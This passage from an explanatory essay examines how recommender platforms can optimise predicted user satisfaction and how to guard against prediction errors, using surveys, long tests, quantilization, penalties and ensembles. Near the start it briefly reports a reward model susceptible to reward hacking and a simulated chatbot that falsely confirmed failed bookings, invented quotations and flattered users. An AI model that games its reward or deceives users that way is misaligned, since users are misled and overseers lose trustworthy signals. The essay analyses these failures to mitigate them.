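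Other findings depend on the system writing its own content. A feed can't tell a user that a failed booking went through, invent a quotation to support a wrong answer, or assure someone that they were right in an argument. It can promote creators who do similar things, but they have to address an audience, so their flattery fits a group better than any one person. Creators also adapt over months, while the simulated chatbot needed only a few rounds of training. The pool of available items also roughly limits how often a feed can show very harmful ones, as the arithmetic for picking the best of many candidates showed.

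The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed recommender trained by reinforcement learning and says that its earlier reward model was susceptible to reward hacking. The engineers compared that reward model with training directly on users' recorded behavior, mainly watch time. Watch time rose by 0.61% with recorded behavior and by 0.54% with the reward model.

Using recorded behavior leaves no prediction errors to exploit, but that behavior is engagement, so this solution brings back the problems of ranking by engagement. To do the same with satisfaction, a platform would need survey answers for most of the videos it shows, and surveys collect far too few.

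### Videos and answers made for one person

A feed loses some protection when the platform generates its own videos, and how much depends on the method. If the platform only picks the best of many versions, the result can't be stranger than what the generator already produces occasionally. If it trains the generator on predicted satisfaction, videos that were extremely rare can become common, as rare responses did with the chatbot that learned to end conversations.

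Making a video for a single viewer would remove another safeguard. When a feed shows an ordinary video to thousands of people, some of them don't share the intended audience's weaknesses, and they can rate it badly or report it. A video made for one person would be rated only by the viewer it was designed to please, unless the platform deliberately showed it to someone else.

Personalized answers, such as the AI summaries above search results, are already closer to chatbots. Wang and colleagues, whose data include 6,589 ratings from a commercial search engine, use their satisfaction model only to evaluate such summaries. If a company trained its summary-writing model to increase predicted satisfaction, the satisfaction model would become a reward model, and its errors would matter much more.

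A company can at least check a summary against the pages it draws on, and Wang and colleagues cite several methods for doing so. An equivalent check for a video meant to entertain would be harder to find.

A platform that writes for its users could also draw on years of viewing history. In Meta's test, a single relevant paragraph about the user increased undue agreement in all 14 models. But the users were fictional, taken from an existing collection, and the researchers had created each message to suit one of them. The effect also shrank by almost half when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message. Most of a real viewing history would be unrelated to the question, so it might have less influence than its size suggests.

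## Safeguards for a satisfaction target

Some safeguards check whether predicted satisfaction still tracks what people value, while others limit the harm when it doesn't. All of them have drawbacks, and most leave at least one of the failures described so far unaddressed.

### Fresh answers as a test

When a platform tests a new ranking, it should judge the result by new survey answers. A second satisfaction model, which Google mainly relied on in its month-long test, may share the errors of the model used for ranking. To collect the answers, a platform can randomly assign users to the old or new ranking and survey them about a random sample of what each group sees. It should keep those answers out of training.

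The rule for showing the survey shouldn't depend on how users behave. Kuaishou's questionnaire, for example, misses people who swipe away immediately. If a new ranking led people to skip bad videos sooner, fewer bad videos would get a rating, and satisfaction would seem to rise.

The main difficulty is the number of survey answers a test needs. Suppose 80% of answers are "satisfied" and a new ranking raises this to 80.4%, about the size of the smaller gain Kuaishou reported. Detecting that change of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 answers from each test group. Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views, so each group would have to watch nearly 1.6 billion videos. At 100 videos per person per day, a one-week test would need about 2.2 million people in each group. Measuring a change of the same size among only 2% of users would take about 50 times as many people, unless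 the platform surveyed those users more often.

Platforms can't simply survey users more often, because people who get too many surveys stop answering them. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users, for example to answer one question a day. A panel would also show how each person's opinion changes as the feed adapts. But people who join a panel for money may not be typical, and they may start to view their feeds more critically than other users do.

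A test is more convincing if its survey question differs from what the ranking model learned to predict. In 2022, Facebook used surveys this way to judge its model trained on signs of dislike. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores for "helps to understand political issues" rose by 3.9% and scores for "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. The platform should also choose its question before it sees the results because, as they point out, a company can keep trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change.

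Fresh answers can show that predictions have drifted away from what users say, but not that the answers themselves are mistaken.

### Tests that run for months

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch, which can be too short to show even whether its effect is good or bad. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, for example, activity was about 0.4% higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but recovered within three months and rose above that of a comparison group. A short test could have led Facebook to drop its quality terms and YouTube to abandon its change.

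Cunningham and colleagues take the later results from books about the companies and don't give the size of the final differences. They also list a case where a short test probably understated an effect. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Their time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment with a similar feed, the average fall over three months was 20%. The tests differed in other ways, so their length may explain only part of the gap.

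People may take months to notice that a feed has become worse and change their habits. This would fit the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users quit suddenly.

The Facebook and YouTube tests measured activity and watch time, which habit can also keep high, so neither shows that retention equals user value. Surveying both groups throughout a long test would help separate habit from satisfaction. But after a year, the feed may have changed what people like, and therefore how they answer. A platform could check for this by asking both groups to rate the same randomly chosen videos at the end. A penalty for shifting users' preferences would need similar evidence.

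Long tests also require some users to keep a feed that the company may believe is worse. By the time a two-year test produces a result, the platform has probably replaced the ranking system it was testing.

### Relying less on the prediction

A platform can also limit how much badly wrong predictions affect the ranking. The simplest way is to demote videos with low predicted satisfaction and ignore differences among the rest, so that a wildly overrated video gets no boost from its high score. But the system then can't use predicted satisfaction to promote the best videos. Engagement still decides the order of the videos that aren't demoted, unless the platform has another signal.

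Negative feedback can help platforms identify what to demote, although Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Some people also report or block posts to hurt an opponent, so some platforms have capped how much any such signal counts.

Quantilization, a method from AI safety research, keeps more of the benefit of optimization. The system picks a post at random from the top fraction q of candidates, such as the top 1%, instead of showing the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. If a harmful kind of post makes up a share s of the candidates, the chance of picking that kind is at most s/q.

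The table applies these rules to the invented pool of posts from the earlier flattery example. About one post in 1,000 in that pool is extremely flattering and bad for users, and the average post has a value of about zero.

| How the system picks from 1,000 candidates | Average value |
|---|---|
| The highest prediction | −2.0 |
| A random one of the top 10 | 1.9 |
| A random one of the top 100 | 1.7 |
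| A random one, excluding the lowest 200 | 0.3 |

The system chooses a flattering post about 64% of the time if it always takes the highest prediction, but only about 10% if it picks at random from the top ten. Without such extreme prediction errors, picking from the top ten would give up about a fifth of the benefit, and picking from the top 100 nearly half. A platform doesn't know how common overrated posts are at the top of its pool, so it has to guess how much benefit to give up. Quantilization also offers little protection if an earlier stage has filled the pool with overrated posts.

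Another approach penalizes the system for moving away from a baseline policy, such as the ranking it used before. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* gives the standard result, which comes from language-model training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the system closer to the baseline. Scoring one point more than another post multiplies a post's likelihood relative to that other post by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 0.25.

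This penalty doesn't reliably limit the effect of extreme errors. When β is 1, a post that scores ten points above the others becomes 22,000 times as likely relative to them, but picking from the top 1% can't make a post more than 100 times as likely as before. If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, a post's lead can't exceed one point, and the penalty limits errors much better.

If the baseline is an engagement ranking, staying close to it preserves much of its clickbait. Kuaishou's engineers found a fixed baseline unsuitable for a recommender that trains continuously, so their baseline was a part of the model that keeps learning from questionnaires. But a moving baseline limits only how far the ranking strays from the baseline's current position, so over a year both could move far from where they started.

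A satisfaction model may also badly overrate a video unlike any it has learned from. To guard against this, the platform can use an ensemble, training several models on different samples of the answers and lowering a video's average score when their predictions differ. Suppose three models give one video 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, and another 0.99, 0.95 and 0.67. The second has the higher average, 0.87 against 0.82. After subtracting one standard deviation from each average, the first scores higher, 0.80 against 0.70.

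Models' predictions also differ for good videos on subjects with few ratings, so penalizing disagreement hurts niche and new creators. The penalty also doesn't reduce flattery that raters consistently enjoy.

Like early stopping, all these methods give up some benefit to limit the harm if the prediction is wrong. None of them improves the prediction. Doing that requires better evidence of what people value.

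### Inferring value from one trusted signal

In their 2020 work on Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues tried to infer from many behaviors at once whether a user valued a notification. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and connected it to the data through one signal they trusted, which they called an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

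To illustrate roughly how the method works with invented numbers, suppose people click "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If 0.2% of the notifications they reply to also get that click, then about 10% of the notifications with replies were unwanted, and a reply indicates value about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives a figure for every other behavior, so designers don't have to choose the weights by hand.

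People are more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, because by then they have seen what it contains. Suppose opening raises the click rate for unwanted notifications from 2% to 8%. If people click it on 2.4% of the notifications they open, then 30% of those opened notifications were unwanted. Using the 2% rate instead would give 120%, which is impossible.

Milli and her co-authors found this problem in Twitter's data. They assumed a starting chance of 50% that a user valued a notification. In a version of the model that ignored the effect of opening, a click lowered that chance to 32%. Once they included the effect, the estimates were 65% for a click, 84% for following a link, 93% for a reply and 95% for lingering more than 12 seconds. The estimates also depended on how signals combined. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in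 through the notification, but not if they were already there.

The anchor fails when people have no reason to click it. The method requires the chance of a "See less often" click to depend on whether the item was valuable, whatever else the user did. Someone who enjoys a false but flattering post won't click the button, so the model will count the post as valuable. The 93% for replies also looks too high for posts that provoke arguments, because X users in the 2026 study replied more to posts that clashed with their values, and an angry reader who wants to keep arguing may not click "See less often".

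The researchers also had to assume how much of the training data was valuable. They assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained on clicks can produce more clicks without more value, which would make the comparison misleading.

They fitted the model to three days of notifications and checked whether its estimates made sense, for example whether a like counted as better evidence than a click. They deliberately left out engagement results, because a measure meant to differ from engagement shouldn't be judged by it. They also propose further checks, including whether the estimates predict survey answers. Without such a check, the work shows how a platform could derive its weights, but not that using them would make users better off.

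### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of visits instead. They build on the model of two selves and assume that moreish content brings people back soon but briefly, while useful content has a weaker effect that lasts longer. In their model, each visit adds the following to the rate at which a user returns:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

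The first term represents moreishness and the second represents usefulness. Each α is the average number of further visits that the content triggers directly, each β is how fast the effect fades, and t is the time in days since the visit. Suppose both kinds of content trigger the same number of visits, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Moreishness then adds four times as much to the return rate as usefulness right after a visit, but only a fifth as much a day later.

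The system uses what a person saw on each visit and when they came back to estimate which features of the content produce the lasting effect. It then ranks by those features and not by the ones that bring only a quick return.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under their assumptions, and they tested their method on simulated users. The method recovered users' preferences well when the two effects faded at clearly different rates, but failed when they faded at the same rate. When moreish content worked even slightly against users' interests, ranking by engagement achieved only about half the possible usefulness, while ranking by the method's estimates came close to the maximum.

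The simulations used far more data than any person produces. In the test of different fading rates, the system learned from about a million visits by one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many. The paper suggests combining the data of similar users, which would help but also blur the differences between them.

Habit is the most serious problem for this method. If moreish content creates a lasting habit, its effect will look like usefulness. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction. Return visits can also miss benefits, because someone who finds a job or finishes learning to cook may stop coming back. The proof also assumes that the feed doesn't respond to when users visited before, but real feeds constantly adapt to past visits.

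### Asking later, and about more than one item

Some platforms wait until a user next opens the app to ask about the whole previous session. But people who quit never see the question, so if a new ranking drives away the least satisfied users, average reported satisfaction could rise.

Users' answers about a whole session are also hard to use for training, because one answer may cover 50 videos without showing which of them mattered. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a feed. Partnership on AI argues that recommenders should choose the feed as a whole, since ten articles on the same subject can make a poor front page even if each is worthwhile.

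Questions about specific experiences can detect changes that questions about general satisfaction miss. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they encountered problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how often people experienced it. In their workshop paper, Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an average change of 1% may really be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They cite work at YouTube that tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of improving the average. Focusing on the most exposed users is sensible if only a few users are susceptible, but the platform has to know what to look for.

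Controls let people correct a feed without waiting for a survey, but platform staff told Partnership on AI that only 1–2% of their users adjust one. One platform represented at a later workshop had increased use by up to ten times with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Even a tenfold increase from 1–2% would leave most people with the default settings.

Defaults also make it hard to tell whether a setting reflects a considered choice. When Instagram let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Many people evidently kept whichever setting they were given.

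### Feeds that follow written requests

Language models let people describe what they want in their own words. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adds a user's request, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", to the ranking as another weighted term. A language model judges how well sample items fit many simulated requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to imitate those judgments. The system can then search the whole catalog rather than only reorder a few candidates.

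The researchers tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters alone and eight minutes with both filters and written requests. On seven-point scales, satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without, and sense of control averaged 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without. People marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without. That difference wasn't significant, but a test with so few people could easily have missed a real loss or gain. The participants were film enthusiasts, and they rated the recommendations before watching the films.

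Many people don't know how to describe a good feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) presents a system that interviews users about why they use social media and what they want to avoid, then builds a feed from the answers. Users preferred these feeds to ones they had described without the interview, and rated the content as more desirable. The comparison shows that the interview helps people say what they want, but it didn't include an engagement-ranked feed.

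*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* includes a preregistered test of whether people could tell their own Twitter feed from a version re-ranked by a value that mattered to them. This check is necessary because a control with no visible effect is useless, but recognizing a value in a feed doesn't mean a person benefits from it.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It infers each person's interests from their activity and lists some of them in plain language. If someone removes "Reality TV" or adds "Painting", the edit overrides anything the system later infers. In a review, 393 users called about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate.

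A randomized test also measured whether a newly added interest led to a matching video the same day. Same-day delivery fell by 8.7 percentage points after removing the ranking boost for new interests, by 11.1 after removing reserved places near the top of the feed, and by 13.7 after removing the dedicated search for matching videos. These sizes depend on the order of removal. A request that only reorders existing candidates may therefore have little effect, since the pool may contain few suitable videos.

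Guo and colleagues also use a separate AI judge so that the system doesn't evaluate itself. Twice a week, the judge checks about 8,000 pairs of videos and requested interests for a match. The system promotes an interest less once the user has seen enough of it, so asking for painting doesn't fill the feed with painting. The delivery tests show that the system does what people ask, but not whether people are better off for having asked. A video can match a requested topic such as painting without being accurate or worth the time.

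### Proxies that fail in different ways

Written requests and return visits are still proxies for satisfaction. Someone may ask for history documentaries because she likes the idea of being someone who watches them. A language model then has to match videos to her request, and creators can learn which features get a video matched.

Using several proxies can still make a system harder to exploit if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the satisfaction model overrates one post in 1,000, and so does the model that compares posts with users' stated goals. If the errors are unrelated, both models overrate only one post in a million. If half of the posts that one model overrates are also overrated by the other, both overrate one in 2,000, and the second model adds little protection. Both could easily overrate posts that flatter a viewer's politics if she has asked for commentary from her own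 side.

The protection also depends on how the platform combines the scores. Suppose a flattering post scores 14 for satisfaction and 0 for the viewer's goals, while a good post scores 3 on both. If the platform adds the scores, the flattering post wins by 14 to 6. If it ranks each post by its lower score, the good post wins by 3 to 0. But this second rule also gives a low rank to a very funny video that has nothing to do with anyone's goals, so a platform would probably want to use it only for subjects where mistakes do serious harm, such as health or politics.

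Because of Goodhart's law, using every available measure in the ranking would leave no independent way to test it. At least one trusted measure therefore has to stay out of the ranking, even though including it might improve the feed in the short run.
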